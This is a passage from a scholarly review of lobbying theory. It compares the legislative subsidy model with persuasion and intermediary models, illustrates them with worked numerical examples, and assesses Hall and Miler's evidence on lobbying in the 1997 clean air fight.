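For a very small match, this gives 1.2 for the strong ally and 1.8 for the weak one. The figures in the table are slightly lower because a 10 per cent match is not very small. When σ is greater than 1, the return falls as *a* rises, so weaker allies return more per hour. When σ equals 1, every ally returns one unit per hour, and when σ is below 1, stronger allies return more. The returns differ because a match works partly by attracting hours that an ally spends elsewhere, which total 80 for the weak ally and only 20 for the strong one.

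Suppose the lobbyist has ten hours and offers one ally a match generous enough to use them all. He would gain about 11.8 units of progress through the strong ally and about 15.8 through the weak one.

This conclusion follows from the appendix, but Hall and Deardorff do not draw it themselves. It qualifies their prediction that lobbyists will lobby their strongest allies most, which they base on the result for simple grants even though they regard the matching grant as closer to real lobbying. They do point out that allies with a higher σ respond more to a match, and they suspect that only a lobbyist with a close and recurring relationship with a legislator could estimate that legislator's σ.

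The qualification affects only the ranking of allies. It gives no reason to lobby opponents, who would use the help against the group or ignore it. The strong ally also remains attractive. If a lobbyist offers everyone the same match, the strong ally will use almost four times as many of his hours as the weak ally, so a researcher who counts contacts would still find that most are with the strong ally. The formula also leaves out the time needed to set up an arrangement. If it takes three hours of meetings to interest the weak ally in an arrangement that will then use two hours, the lobbyist may do better to stay with the ally who already returns his calls.

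Whether lobbying resembles a simple grant or a match is partly an empirical question. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, treat it as a simple grant and find that legislators whose local industries demand many tariff exemptions also sponsor more exemptions for other industries. Help with one industry's bills seems to leave them more capacity for the rest. But a match would have the same effect if σ were below 1, because legislators would then use some of the hours it saved them on other work. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, found some evidence of the opposite. Legislators who were lobbied heavily on other issues were less effective on a given issue, as a match with a high σ would imply, but the pattern weakened when they compared the same legislator and issue across periods. The size of σ therefore remains open, as does the question of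 which allies are the best use of a lobbyist's time.

### What the theory predicts

Hall and Deardorff derive eleven hypotheses, which fall under four subjects.

Four of the model's predictions concern whom lobbyists target. Lobbyists will lobby their allies, and they will lobby their strongest allies most. An ally is stronger the more progress on other issues they would give up for progress on the lobbyist's issue. Lobbyists will not lobby their enemies, because they have no practical way to reduce the hours an opponent's office can work. They will seldom lobby uncommitted legislators, because they can't tell whether those legislators would use the help for the cause, against it or not at all. The model differs most clearly from persuasion theory on this last prediction, since persuasion theory expects lobbyists to target uncommitted legislators first.

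Three more predictions concern legislators' effort. An ally's effort will rise as lobbyists help her more, and it will rise most among the strongest allies. Lobbying an uncommitted or hostile legislator will not make her more active, because a group tailors its material to its own side, although an opponent could also use a few things, such as a private count of votes. Hall and Wayman had predicted something similar about allies, but they expected contributions to produce the extra effort, whereas in the subsidy model lobbyists' help produces it.

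In the worked example, the strong ally's own staff spent two fewer hours on the issue after the simple grant, although total work on it rose by eight hours. A researcher who measured effort by asking the ally's aides how they had spent their week would therefore find a decrease, while one who counted the office's amendments, statements and questions would find an increase. The prediction makes most sense as one about what an office produces.

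Two of the model's hypotheses are that legislators will give access to groups that share their aims, even if those groups lack money or mass memberships, and that help from such groups will make allied legislators more active. This accounts for think tanks and consumer groups, which are hard to explain with exchange theory, because a good analysis is useful in Washington even if its author can't deliver votes in a legislator's district. Hall and Deardorff cite Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist who studied citizen groups and reported that these groups see research and a reputation for accuracy as their advantage over other lobbyists. Citizen groups' reports also tend to get more favourable press coverage than those of corporations and trade associations.

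The remaining two predictions concern productive offices. Among equally committed allies, lobbyists will choose those who can get the most done, and lobbying will make those allies more active. Committee chairs and majority party leaders are the obvious choices because they have staff and control which bills advance. In a very partisan chamber, just belonging to the majority may make a legislator more productive.

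In the model, such an office has a higher *r*. Suppose two legislators each have 100 hours, a weight of 1 and a σ of 2, but an hour's work produces twice as much progress for a committee chair as for an ordinary member. The ordinary member spends 50 hours on the issue, and a simple grant of ten hours adds five units of progress. The chair spends about 67 hours on it because she achieves more per hour, and the same grant adds about 13 units. This difference is larger than the one between the strong and weak allies in the earlier example, which suggests that a moderately keen chair can be a better target than a passionate member with no seat on the committee.

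The theory also avoids some problems with rival theories. Lobbyists and legislators owe each other nothing, so neither can cheat the other and there is no illegal bargain to enforce. Opposing lobbyists will seldom compete in the same office, because each side works with its own allies. Legislators also have a reason to contact lobbyists first. Hall and Deardorff cite work by David Whiteman, who found that congressional offices often ask like-minded lobbyists for help, and that lobbyists sometimes feel pressure to provide it.

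Hall and Deardorff's claim about honesty is less secure. They argue that a lobbyist has no reason to mislead a legislator who wants the same thing. Most groups have made their aims public through testimony, reports and press releases, so a legislator can usually tell who her allies are, and a lie can ruin a lobbyist's career. But in the model the lobbyist cares about one issue and the legislator cares about many, so he would like her to spend more time on his issue than she would choose to. If he could convince the weak ally that it was as important as everything else she works on, raising her weight from 1/4 to 1, she would increase her time from 20 hours to 50 without any labour from him, a far larger increase than either grant achieved. A lobbyist therefore has a motive to exaggerate the urgency of a problem even to an ally, though he may have none to misstate what a bill would do about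 it.

The legislator may act strategically too. In the example, the strong ally cut her own hours as soon as she received the simple grant, and an ally who expected such a grant could plan around it. Ellis and Groll's later model in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* allows for this by treating subsidies as something policymakers induce as well as something lobbyists choose to give.

### When lobbyists try to persuade

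Lobbyists do sometimes chase undecided legislators, and a theory that denied it would be wrong. Hall and Deardorff accordingly present the subsidy as one strategy on a menu that also includes exchange and persuasion. They expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position when three conditions hold together:

- the legislator appears to have a weak preference on the issue;
- a public vote is likely to decide the matter;
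- the outcome of that vote is in doubt.

A legislator with a weak preference on an issue is a poor target for a subsidy, because she would use most of it on other issues. Her weak preference also makes her a good target for persuasion. She has put little effort into learning about the issue, so a lobbyist's information may sway her, and she has little attachment to her current position. But persuading her is worthwhile only if there will be a vote and it might be close.

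The imaginary committee of 21, whose bill was two votes short, met all three conditions, which is why a week spent with the bill's supporters looked foolish. A few months earlier, the bill might have had no finished text and no place on the chair's schedule. A lobbyist would then have had good reason to spend the week with supporters who could write the text and press the chair to schedule the bill.

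Hall and Deardorff think that the three conditions seldom coincide, and that when they do, it is mostly just before major votes in committee or on the floor. Most legislators have several reasons for their positions, so those positions are hard to shift. Much of the bargaining over a large bill also happens in committee or in private, where no public vote settles it. Hall and Deardorff cite earlier studies of Congress in support but do not count how often the conditions coincide, so their claim about frequency is a judgement.

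Even before a close vote, a lobbyist may prefer to work through an allied legislator. The lobbyist can tell the ally which colleagues are wavering and what worries them, then let the ally persuade them. Statistical studies that link each legislator's vote to the lobbyists who contacted that legislator would miss this influence, because the lobbyist never contacted the colleague whose vote changed.

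Groups can also change legislators' priorities by mobilising voters. Hall and Deardorff imagine a campaign by the American Lung Association that teaches parents how air pollution harms children with asthma. A legislator who strongly favours stricter pollution limits would have voted for them anyway, but she now works harder to pass them because more of her voters will give her credit. A strong opponent may still vote against the limits but do less to stop them, so that parents find it harder to blame him for the result. Only a legislator near the middle is likely to change her vote. A study of votes alone would therefore capture only the smallest part of the campaign's effect.

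Contributions play a small part in this model. A few hundred dollars can show a legislator that a group shares her aims, and may help the group get a phone call returned, which the lobbyist can use to offer help. Hall and Deardorff suspect that contributions would have little direct effect on legislators' effort once researchers accounted for lobbying. The experiment with the CREDO donors is consistent with contributions helping groups gain access, since senior officials were more willing to meet donors, but it did not measure whether donors offered help at those meetings.

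Allowing for persuasion brings subsidy theory closer to what lobbyists do but makes it harder to refute. Visits to uncommitted legislators just before a close vote would be consistent with both subsidy theory and persuasion theory. The better test is what lobbyists do during the long periods when no vote is near. If they regularly visit uncommitted legislators then, that would count against Hall and Deardorff's theory.

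### Allies who want different policies

The model treats an ally as someone who shares the group's objective, but Hall and Deardorff concede that people who share an objective can disagree about the policy that should achieve it. Suppose a health group wants a strict, immediate limit on ozone. A committee chair also wants cleaner air, but her district has a steelworks, and she favours a looser limit phased in over ten years. Another member agrees with the group on every detail but has no seat on the committee and little chance of passing anything. The group has to choose between helping the chair, who will write a bill it only half likes, and helping the other member, who may never get a bill to a vote.

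This choice was left for later work. *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking* (Judd 2022) takes up a version of it. The paper finds that a moderate group can gain from access to a relatively extreme politician and lose from access to some who are closer to the centre. This happens because other legislators change their votes and proposals when they expect the group to have influence.

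If the health group does work with the chair, it can no longer be as frank with her as the basic model assumes. Its analysts may find that the phased limit would prevent nearly as many asthma attacks as the strict one. Telling her would strengthen her case for the weaker bill, so the group has a reason to leave the finding out of its briefing. She may also keep the parts of its draft she likes and bargain away the rest. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge both risks, which are greater when the group's and the chair's preferred policies are further apart.

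## Persuading a majority through allied legislators

Persuasion theorists suggest that interest groups lobby legislators who already agree with them because these allies can pass the groups' information on to less friendly colleagues.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes use intermediaries before close votes. In several later models, this is the main reason to lobby allies, and those models differ from subsidy theory on which allies a group should choose.

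### One meeting instead of many

Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, finds that when access to legislators is costly, a group will prefer to give information to allies, who use it to persuade less sympathetic members. An ally wants the bill to pass and sees her colleagues every day, while an opponent could keep the information to herself.

In the model, a group can also take advantage of majority voting by crafting different messages for different winning coalitions, since it doesn't need everyone's vote. Schnakenberg finds that this kind of lobbying leaves legislators worse off in expectation.

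Suppose three legislators are voting on a research centre that will go to one of their districts, and only the group promoting it knows which. The legislator who gets the centre gains 3 points, and the other two each lose 2 points in costs. Without further information, each legislator sees a one in three chance of getting it, expects to lose a third of a point, and votes no.

Now the group truthfully names one district that will not get the centre, choosing at random between the two it could name. The other two legislators each have an even chance of gaining 3 points or losing 2, so they vote yes and the proposal passes. Over 300 proposals passed this way, each legislator gains 300 points from the 100 centres she gets and loses 400 points on the other 200.

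Nobody lied, and each legislator voted sensibly given what she knew. If one of them ignored the group and always voted no, she would lose 200 points instead of 100, because the only centres that still passed would be those her district had no chance of getting.

### Why the keenest ally may be no use

*Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020) shows that an interest group may prefer to work through an intermediary even if it can talk to every legislator freely. This could help explain why a group with friends throughout the legislature would still rely on a few of them, which difficulty gaining access can't. The group shows an allied legislator hard evidence, and she endorses the proposal. Her colleagues then view the proposal more favorably, provided she is moderate enough, because they learn very little from the endorsement of someone who would support almost anything the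 group wanted.

*Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) develops the idea in a model that three legislators are enough to illustrate. Suppose a reform's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each legislator wants to pass it only if its quality reaches her standard. The friendly legislator's standard is 50, the middle legislator's is 70 and the sceptic's is 90. The reform needs two votes to pass, and the middle legislator chairs the committee. The group knows the reform's quality and wants it to pass regardless. It can withhold its evidence but can't falsify it.

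With no evidence, the middle legislator expects a quality of 50 and votes no. If the group can only publish its evidence, she votes yes when the quality is at least 70, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Withholding weak evidence doesn't help the group, because she assumes it would have published anything good enough to convince her.

Now suppose the group shows its evidence only to the friendly legislator, who endorses any reform with a quality of at least 50. The middle legislator knows that endorsed reforms have an average quality of 75. That is above her standard, so she votes for them, and a reform passes 50 per cent of the time. The group gains the reforms between 50 and 70, which she would have rejected if she had seen the evidence.

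The result depends on how demanding the friend is:

| Friend's standard | Average quality of reforms she endorses | Does the middle legislator follow her? | Chance that the reform passes | Gain over publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | No | 30% | None |
| 40 | 70 | Just | 60% | 30 points |
| 50 | 75 | Yes | 50% | 20 points |
| 60 | 80 | Yes | 40% | 10 points |
| 70 | 85 | Yes | 30% | None |

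The friend with a standard of 20 is the group's most reliable supporter, but she can't convince anyone. The group can still publish its evidence, so it does no worse than before. In symbols, with standards on a scale from 0 to 1, let *c*ⱼ be the friend's standard and *c*ₘ the middle legislator's. When the middle legislator is also the chair, the friend is useful if

2*c*ₘ − 1 ≤ *c*ⱼ < *c*ₘ

and the connection is then worth *c*ₘ − *c*ⱼ, the increase in the chance that the reform passes. The best intermediary is therefore the friendliest legislator whom the majority still believes.

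The arrangement also requires the group to keep its strong evidence private. If it published every result above 70, the middle legislator would conclude that any reform backed only by an endorsement fell short of her standard.

She benefits less from relying on her colleague than she would if the group published. When the group publishes, 30 per cent of reforms pass and exceed her standard by 15 points on average, so her average benefit over all reforms is 4.5 points. If she follows a colleague with a standard of 50, her average benefit is 2.5 points, and with a standard of 40 it is zero. Unlike the legislators voting on the research centre, she never does worse than with no lobbying, because her vote decides the outcome and she can always ignore the endorsement.

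A competing group would limit how far the first group could exploit her. Awad finds that competition forces groups to use more moderate intermediaries, so each group has less influence than it would have alone.

### What a connection is worth

Suppose the sceptic replaces the middle legislator as chair and now controls whether the reform comes to a vote. If she allows a vote, the group can publish its evidence, and a majority will pass any reform with a quality of at least 70. Those reforms average 85, which is below her standard of 90, so she refuses to schedule the vote.

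The friendly legislator can no longer help the group, because the chair trusts that legislator's judgement even less than the majority's. Only private access to the chair helps. If the group can show the chair its evidence beforehand, she will schedule the reforms that reach 90, which gives the group a 10 per cent chance of success instead of none. If her standard were 80, she would trust the majority enough to allow a vote anyway, and the group would gain nothing from private access. A connection to a chair can therefore become more valuable as the chair becomes less friendly.

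Awad and Minaudier conclude that researchers can't judge the value of a connection to a legislator from that legislator's views and powers alone. Two legislators with identical opinions may attract different contributions because their colleagues differ. This is a problem for studies that use contributions to estimate how close a legislator is to a group, at least where donors are paying for access.

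Their model also explains less lobbying of friends than it first seems to. Awad and Minaudier define a friendly legislator as one who would support the reform without further evidence, which means a standard of 50 or lower. A connection to such a legislator is valuable only if neither the middle legislator nor the chair has a standard above 75. On more divisive issues, the useful connections are with legislators who initially oppose the reform, such as one with a standard of 65 who can influence another with a standard of 80.

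Groups with doubtful evidence have fewer useful intermediaries but more to gain from each. In the case where the middle legislator is chair, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the group's evidence is worthless, though nobody can tell when it is. The middle legislator now votes yes only if the apparent quality is at least 75, so publishing succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. A friend with a standard of 50 can still get the reform passed half the time, which raises the value of the connection from 20 points to 25. A friend with a standard of 40 no longer convinces anyone.

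Private connections can lose value when legislators can easily check the evidence, but they can gain value when checking is moderately difficult. More research staff in a legislature would therefore not necessarily make connections less important. Awad and Minaudier think their model suits technical questions such as the regulation of complex financial products, where the group has expertise that legislators lack. It suits abortion or civil rights less well, because ideology matters more than expertise on those issues.

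### When the evidence changes the ally's own mind

An intermediary in these models does little more than read the evidence and announce a view. In practice, she also needs time to check the evidence and turn a proposal into law. Ellis and Groll include these demands on her time in a model with one legislator and one interest group. Their legislator wants to choose the policy in the public interest but isn't sure which one that is, whereas Hall and Deardorff's legislator already knows what she wants.

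The group first decides whether to pay for research whose results the legislator will see. She then decides whether to investigate for herself. Next, the group can offer her resources for drafting the reform and building a coalition. Finally, she either passes the reform or keeps the existing policy.

Let α be the value she places on a correct decision and *c* the cost of passing a reform. She passes it only if she believes that the chance it is right is at least

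½ + *c*/(2α)

Suppose the legislator gains 100 points from a correct decision and loses 20 by passing a reform, so she needs to be 60 per cent sure the reform is right before passing it. She loses another 10 points if she investigates, which gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. She then investigates if she initially puts the chance that the reform is right between about 39 and 77 per cent. Otherwise she decides without investigating, keeping the existing policy below that range and passing the reform above it.

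Ellis and Groll count five motives for informational lobbying in their published article. In their 2018 draft, they explain four, which they call persuasion, insurance, substitution and commitment.

The group can use a study to persuade a legislator who would otherwise dismiss the reform. If she is 30 per cent sure that the reform is good, a favourable study raises her belief to 63 per cent, assuming it is as accurate as her own investigation would be. She then thinks the question worth investigating, and the reform passes if her own result is also favourable. This gives the reform a 22 per cent chance of passing, compared with none if the group does nothing.

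The group can also use research as insurance with a legislator who is already optimistic. If she is 75 per cent confident in the reform, she would investigate and pass it 65 per cent of the time. If the group does a study first and the result is favourable, she passes the reform at once. If the result is unfavourable, she is still confident enough to investigate, so the group gets a second chance. With the study, the reform passes 81 per cent of the time.

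The substitution motive arises when the group would rather have the legislator rely on its research than do her own. Suppose the group's method approves 90 per cent of good reforms and 40 per cent of bad ones, while hers approves 80 per cent of good ones and 20 per cent of bad ones. If she is initially 65 per cent sure that the reform is good, she will act on either result from the group's study without investigating further. The reform then passes 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if she investigates herself. The group may also prefer its own research because it is cheaper.

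Commitment is the strangest of the four motives. Suppose the same legislator has the resources to investigate the reform or to pass it, but not both. If she expects the group to help her do both, she will investigate, and she may find a reason to reject it. The group can prevent this by spending its money on a study too weak to change her mind, which leaves it unable to help her. Since she could no longer act on a favourable result if she investigated, she passes the reform on her existing belief.

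### How a shortage attracts help

The legislator can also use her limited budget strategically. With 30 points, she can both investigate and carry out a reform. With only 20, she has 10 left after investigating, and the group will supply the missing 10 if the result is favourable and it values the reform at 10 or more. If she doesn't investigate, she has enough for the reform and receives nothing. Investigating therefore reduces the points she must spend on the reform herself, so she does it over a wider range of beliefs, from about 34 to 83 per cent.

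Ellis and Groll take the size of the legislator's budget as given, but she chooses to spend part of it on an investigation, knowing that the group will cover the shortfall. This can work against the group. A legislator with 30 points who is 82 per cent sure passes the reform without checking. With 20 points, she investigates, and the chance of reform falls to 69 per cent.

Her decision also becomes slightly worse. She is right 80 per cent of the time if she follows the result of her investigation, compared with 82 per cent if she passes the reform without checking. Extra investigation doesn't always do harm, but here she investigates partly to get the subsidy.

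In this model, groups subsidise legislators who end up supporting them, whatever those legislators believed at the start. A researcher who recorded the legislators' positions only afterwards would see groups helping their allies. A researcher who also knew the original positions might conclude that the groups had bought the legislators' support, even if the evidence had convinced them.

Ellis and Groll cite the drug company Merck's campaign for its vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Merck supplied policymakers with information, drafted legislation and mobilised female legislators and physicians. Within a year, 24 states had bills that would require the vaccine for teenage girls. Policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts and resources. The campaign combined practical help with persuasion, so studying only one would leave out much of what Merck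 did.

### Lobbyists who choose their clients

Professional lobbyists, as well as legislators, can make a group's case. Groll and O'Halloran (2025) describe growing interest in these intermediaries in *Delegation and Lobbying*, noting that they may offer personal contacts or resources useful for policy. Hirsch, Kang and colleagues argue in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* that a lobbyist's value comes from his choice of clients.

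In their model, a group wants a favour from a politician, who doesn't know whether granting it would serve her own interests and has little time to find out. The lobbyist does know. If he took every client who could pay, she would learn nothing from his visits, so he has to turn some away. But the more she trusts him, the more a client with a weak case will pay for his endorsement. A lobbyist who shares her politics, or cares about her personally, finds it easier to refuse that money because he would dislike the result. She therefore trusts him more, and he can charge higher fees.

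Hirsch and colleagues tested this with the detailed reports of contacts that American law requires lobbyists for foreign clients to file. Over two Congresses, lobbyists were more likely to have contacted politicians who were ideologically close to them, and charged more for those contacts. But when a lobbyist and a politician were in contact, the lobbyist represented fewer clients to that politician if the two were ideologically closer. This fits the idea that lobbyists are more selective about the clients they represent to their allies, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sell access to anyone who pays. It doesn't show that the clients they turned away had weaker cases, and domestic lobbying may work differently.

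*Who Lobbies Whom?* presents a model in which groups can lobby for themselves if their issues often become politically prominent, because a policymaker can reward their honesty with future access. Groups whose issues rarely become prominent can't count on that reward, so they have to hire a professional lobbyist to vouch for them. To get help to a legislator, these groups may need to find a lobbyist she already trusts.

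### How to tell help from persuasion

Both subsidy theory and the intermediary models can explain why lobbyists meet with allies, so a researcher has to look at what the allies do next to tell the two apart. An ally who receives only a subsidy will use it to draft text, question witnesses or challenge an agency, even if no colleague's vote is at stake. An intermediary will concentrate on persuading the colleagues whose votes are needed to pass the bill.

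Some uses of the material fit both theories. Ellis and Groll report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech gave talking points to 42 House members, divided equally between the parties. The members submitted them to the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, with few or no changes. This saved the members some writing, but the lobbyists may also have hoped to influence other members.

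The choice of allies is a better test, but a preference for moderate allies can fit both theories, because subsidy theory can also favour weaker allies if help draws enough of their time away from other issues. The two theories differ more clearly when an ally's colleagues change. Suppose an election replaces the middle legislator, whose standard was 70, with one whose standard is 80. The ally with a standard of 50 can no longer persuade a majority, so a group that needs an intermediary should turn to someone with a standard of at least 60. A group that was only subsidising her work has no reason to drop her, because her views and office haven't changed. The test works best when the election leaves the same party in control, because she would also become less productive if her party lost its majority.

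Researchers can also check whether colleagues change their positions after hearing from the ally. Persuasion through an intermediary requires some of them to do so, whereas a subsidy can succeed without changing anyone's mind, for example by helping the ally write a popular bill in time for a vote. Researchers have to compare positions on the same bill text, because an ally with more help may win votes by negotiating amendments. They also need a record of the ally's own position before the group first approached her, in case the group persuaded her.

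Publishing the evidence would be another test. If the middle legislator had been relying on her friend's endorsement, she would turn against reforms with a quality between 50 and 70 once she could judge them herself. If the group had only been helping an ally with work they both wanted done, publication would not defeat any reforms in this way.

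## Whom lobbyists contact and whether their help makes allies work harder

Researchers seldom know which lobbyists approached a legislator or where she stood beforehand. The federal reports that Bombardini and Trebbi describe list each lobbyist's clients, fees and issues, but the law does not require lobbyists to name the legislators they target. Most studies of targeting therefore rely on surveys of lobbyists or on inferences from spending, as de Figueiredo and Richter note. Hirsch and colleagues instead used reports on foreign clients, which do name the legislators.

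Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, had better data than most researchers. They obtained a private record of legislators' positions before the lobbying began, and they asked lobbyists on both sides how often they had contacted each legislator. They studied the clean air dispute that they had earlier used to illustrate subsidy theory.

### The fight over clean air standards

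President Clinton approved Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits on smog and soot in June 1997. In the months before, medical experts testified that the limits would help elderly people, children with asthma and others with heart or lung disease. Steelmakers, manufacturers, mining companies and utilities faced large costs and warned Congress of job losses. Toxicologists and epidemiologists on industry's side questioned whether airborne particles of a particular size made people sicker.

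Most attempts to overturn the rule by legislation came after the agency had made it final. Until then, members of Congress mainly wrote to the agency and spoke at hearings. Subsidy theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on allies during such a period, because no close vote is near. But Hall and Miler thought this case would involve more persuasion than usual, since both sides could foresee a later fight in Congress and had started building coalitions early.

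The study covers the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw clean air standards. Hall and Miler measured each member's effort by counting their substantive arguments for or against the proposal in letters to the EPA and at five hearings. Two people coded the documents separately, and their counts correlated at 0.74. Individual members made up to 40 arguments against the proposal and up to 22 in favour.

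To measure lobbying, Hall and Miler interviewed nine of the 14 main industry lobbyists and six of the eight who worked for a coalition of health and environmental groups. Each lobbyist went down a list of the committee's members and estimated how often they had spoken to each member or that member's staff, in person or by phone. Industry's contacts outnumbered the coalition's by about two to one. These figures are rough, and lobbyists may remember more conversations with members who were later vocal.

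The members' positions came from the coalition's own records, in which its leaders had rated every member's likely support more than a month before lobbying began. The leaders relied mostly on voting scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental organisation, and adjusted some of them from experience. Hall and Miler treated members in the top fifth of the 0-to-100 scale as the coalition's allies and those in the bottom fifth as industry's. Because the ratings came before the 1997 campaign, the campaign can't have created the agreement they measured.

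### Contacts with allies and with everyone else

Both sides spoke mostly to their allies:

| | Contacts with allies compared with uncommitted members | Contacts with allies compared with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Health and environmental coalition | More than 2 to 1 | More than 4 to 1 |
| Industry | More than 3 to 1 | Almost 6 to 1 |

These ratios compare total contacts, so they also depend on how many members fell into each category. The sizes of the categories can't explain the contrast between allies and opponents. Industry's allies were the coalition's opponents, so a surplus of them would have raised industry's ratio and lowered the coalition's, yet both ratios were high. The contrast between allies and uncommitted members is less certain, because if industry had three times as many allies as there were uncommitted members, it would reach a ratio of three to one by contacting every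 member equally.

Hall and Miler also found almost no relationship between the two sides' contacts with the same member. This is a problem for the theory of counteractive lobbying, which holds that a group lobbies a friendly member because the other side has lobbied her.

Earlier studies had similar findings. Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, used pairs of interest groups and House committee members to study which groups lobbied which members. Groups gave their allies on the committee the highest priority. Hojnacki and Kimball explain this by both help and persuasion through intermediaries, since allies can shape a bill to suit the group and lobby their colleagues for it. De Figueiredo and Richter list Ken Kollman's *Inviting Friends to Lobby* (1997) among other studies that found that groups lobby allies. They also cite a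 1999 article by Hojnacki and Kimball as evidence that lobbyists seek out the sponsors and cosponsors of bills, who have some control over what the legislature considers.

But Hojnacki and Kimball found that groups with ample resources also directly lobbied undecided members and opponents. Industry didn't follow this pattern in the clean air fight. Reports at the time put its lobbying spending at over $40 million, far more than the coalition could afford, yet it concentrated its contacts on allies more heavily than the coalition did. The two findings are compatible if rich groups lobby beyond their allies only when they need votes, but neither study tests that explanation.

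The strongest contrary evidence comes from *On Whose Door to Knock?* (Miller, 2022), which reports a conjoint experiment with federal lobbyists and policy advocates. In this kind of experiment, people choose between imaginary options whose features the researcher varies at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. When asked whom they would target to advance a proposal, participants favoured members who were undecided or only weakly supportive. They also favoured members whose positions gave them influence over the proposal at its current stage.

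The preference for undecided members contradicts subsidy theory, at least if lobbyists do what they say they would do. The preference for weak supporters may not, because the worked example of matching grants showed that a weak ally can return more per hour than a strong one. The experiment also measured something different from the contact counts. Miller asked lobbyists whom they would choose to approach, while Hall and Miler counted every conversation, including those that a legislator's staff had started, and allies are the most likely to call. A lobbyist could therefore aim for undecided members and still spend most of the week talking to allies.

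Officials' own choices can produce a similar pattern. Miller's *The President Will See Whom Now?* (2022) finds that presidents focus their contact on groups that share their preferences or have ample resources, because they want those groups to mobilise behind their goals. Miller argues that presidents control this contact more than other institutions do, so the finding may not apply to Congress. But it shows why a record of meetings between allies isn't enough to tell who wanted the meeting.

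### Whether lobbied allies did more

To see whether contact went with effort, Hall and Miler used a statistical model that allows for two kinds of silence. A member may make no arguments against a rule because she doesn't oppose it, or because she opposes it but has other things to do. Let ψ (psi) be the chance that she doesn't hold the position at all, and μ (mu) the number of arguments the model expects from her if she does. The chance that she says nothing is

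ψ + (1 − ψ)e^(−μ)

and the chance that she makes some larger number of arguments, *y*, is

(1 − ψ)e^(−μ)μ^*y* / *y*!

If ψ is 20 per cent and μ is 2, she has a 31 per cent chance of staying silent. Twenty percentage points of that are the chance that she doesn't oppose the rule, and the other eleven are the chance that she opposes it but never says so. Hall and Miler estimated ψ from each member's party and prior rating, and μ from the member's contacts with lobbyists, committee positions, prior rating, and the pollution and manufacturing jobs in the member's district.

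Allies made more arguments when friendly lobbyists contacted them more often. The model predicts that an environmentally minded subcommittee member who had no contact with the coalition would make about one argument, the equivalent of cosigning a letter or submitting a prepared statement. With 30 contacts, it predicts almost four. For an industry ally, the prediction rises from 2.5 arguments with no contact to about four with 30 contacts. With 80 contacts, the increase is ten arguments.

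Per contact, then, the coalition got at least as much from its allies as industry did. Industry's advantage was the number of contacts. It had 30 or more with each of nine members, while the coalition had more than 30 with only one. These results support the prediction that groups without much money can make their allies more active, and show how a richer opponent can outwork them.

Hall and Miler report that lobbying had a greater effect on committee leaders. Going from no contacts to 20 added three times as many arguments for a subcommittee chair as for an ordinary subcommittee member. Much of this difference follows from the form of their model, in which each contact raises the expected number of arguments by a fixed percentage, so anyone who starts with a higher number gains more. Because they did not estimate a separate percentage for leaders, the difference is weaker support than it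 seems for the prediction that lobbying works best through productive offices.

Lobbying uncommitted members and opponents had no detectable effect on how much they said for the lobbyist's side. There were fewer such contacts, but even with a generous margin of error, the estimates for uncommitted members are well below those for allies. This is limited evidence against persuasion, because an uncommitted member whom industry persuaded to stay quiet, or to vote its way a year later, would not have added an argument to the count. Lobbyists on both sides did tell Hall and Miler that they had tried to get weakly committed members to sign letters that more active members had written.

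Contributions did not predict allies' effort either, although more than half the committee had received at least 30,000 dollars from industry PACs in the previous election cycle, and one member had received 153,000. Their estimated effect on allies was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of friendly lobbying remained. Hall and Wayman had argued that money buys effort, which would imply that industry's best-funded allies attacked the rule hardest. Industry's money also did not appear to buy silence from members who supported the rule. One cycle's giving may be a poor measure of a long relationship, and firms gave this money with many issues in mind. Still, the study compared contributions and lobbying in the same dispute, and only lobbying predicted effort.

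The results are also consistent with the assumption that legislators' time is scarce. Supporters of the rule who held leadership posts on other committees, and so had less time for clean air, made about one argument fewer than otherwise similar members. The estimate for opponents was comparable but less certain.

In the interviews, lobbyists described explaining research, assembling data and drafting questions for hearings. One said that many congressional aides were fresh out of college and didn't know the issue, and that his coalition got "panic calls" just before hearings from staff who needed questions for their members to ask. Another said he spent much of his time working out who was on his side and then planning strategy with them, which is the kind of political intelligence and labour the theory describes.

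### Would the allies have been active anyway?

The panic calls also point to a weakness in the evidence. An aide who calls a lobbyist for questions works for a member who already plans to speak. The call adds to the count of contacts and the speech to the count of arguments, but the lobbyist didn't cause the member to take part. More generally, if lobbyists choose allies they expect to be active, contact and effort will rise together even when the help achieves nothing.

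Hall and Miler doubted that this explained their results. They reasoned that a lobbyist who expects one ally to be active anyway should spend his time on an ally who otherwise wouldn't be. They also argued that lobbyists can't easily predict who will be active, since a change in the legislative calendar can push agency oversight off a member's schedule at short notice.

The first argument is in tension with subsidy theory, which predicts that lobbyists will favour their strongest and most productive allies. These members are the most likely to be active without help. If the theory is right about whom lobbyists choose, a simple comparison of lobbied and unlobbied allies will therefore overstate the effect of lobbying.

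Hall and Miler also tested for the problem statistically. They predicted each member's contacts from the study's other variables and four more: how often news articles on clean air had mentioned the member in the previous Congress, the member's last vote share, party, and years on the committee. The difference between predicted and actual contacts should include any private hunch a lobbyist had about who would be active. If such hunches were driving the results, that difference should also predict arguments. It didn't, and the estimated effect of friendly lobbying stayed large. A second test using a similar method gave the same answer.

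These tests work only if the additional facts affect arguments solely by attracting lobbyists, which is doubtful for at least two of those facts. A member whom reporters quoted on clean air in the last Congress would probably have had plenty to say in this one anyway, and a long-serving member knows the subject better. With only 51 members, the tests could also miss a moderate bias. They make it less likely that selection explains the whole effect, but they can't show how much of the effect is real.

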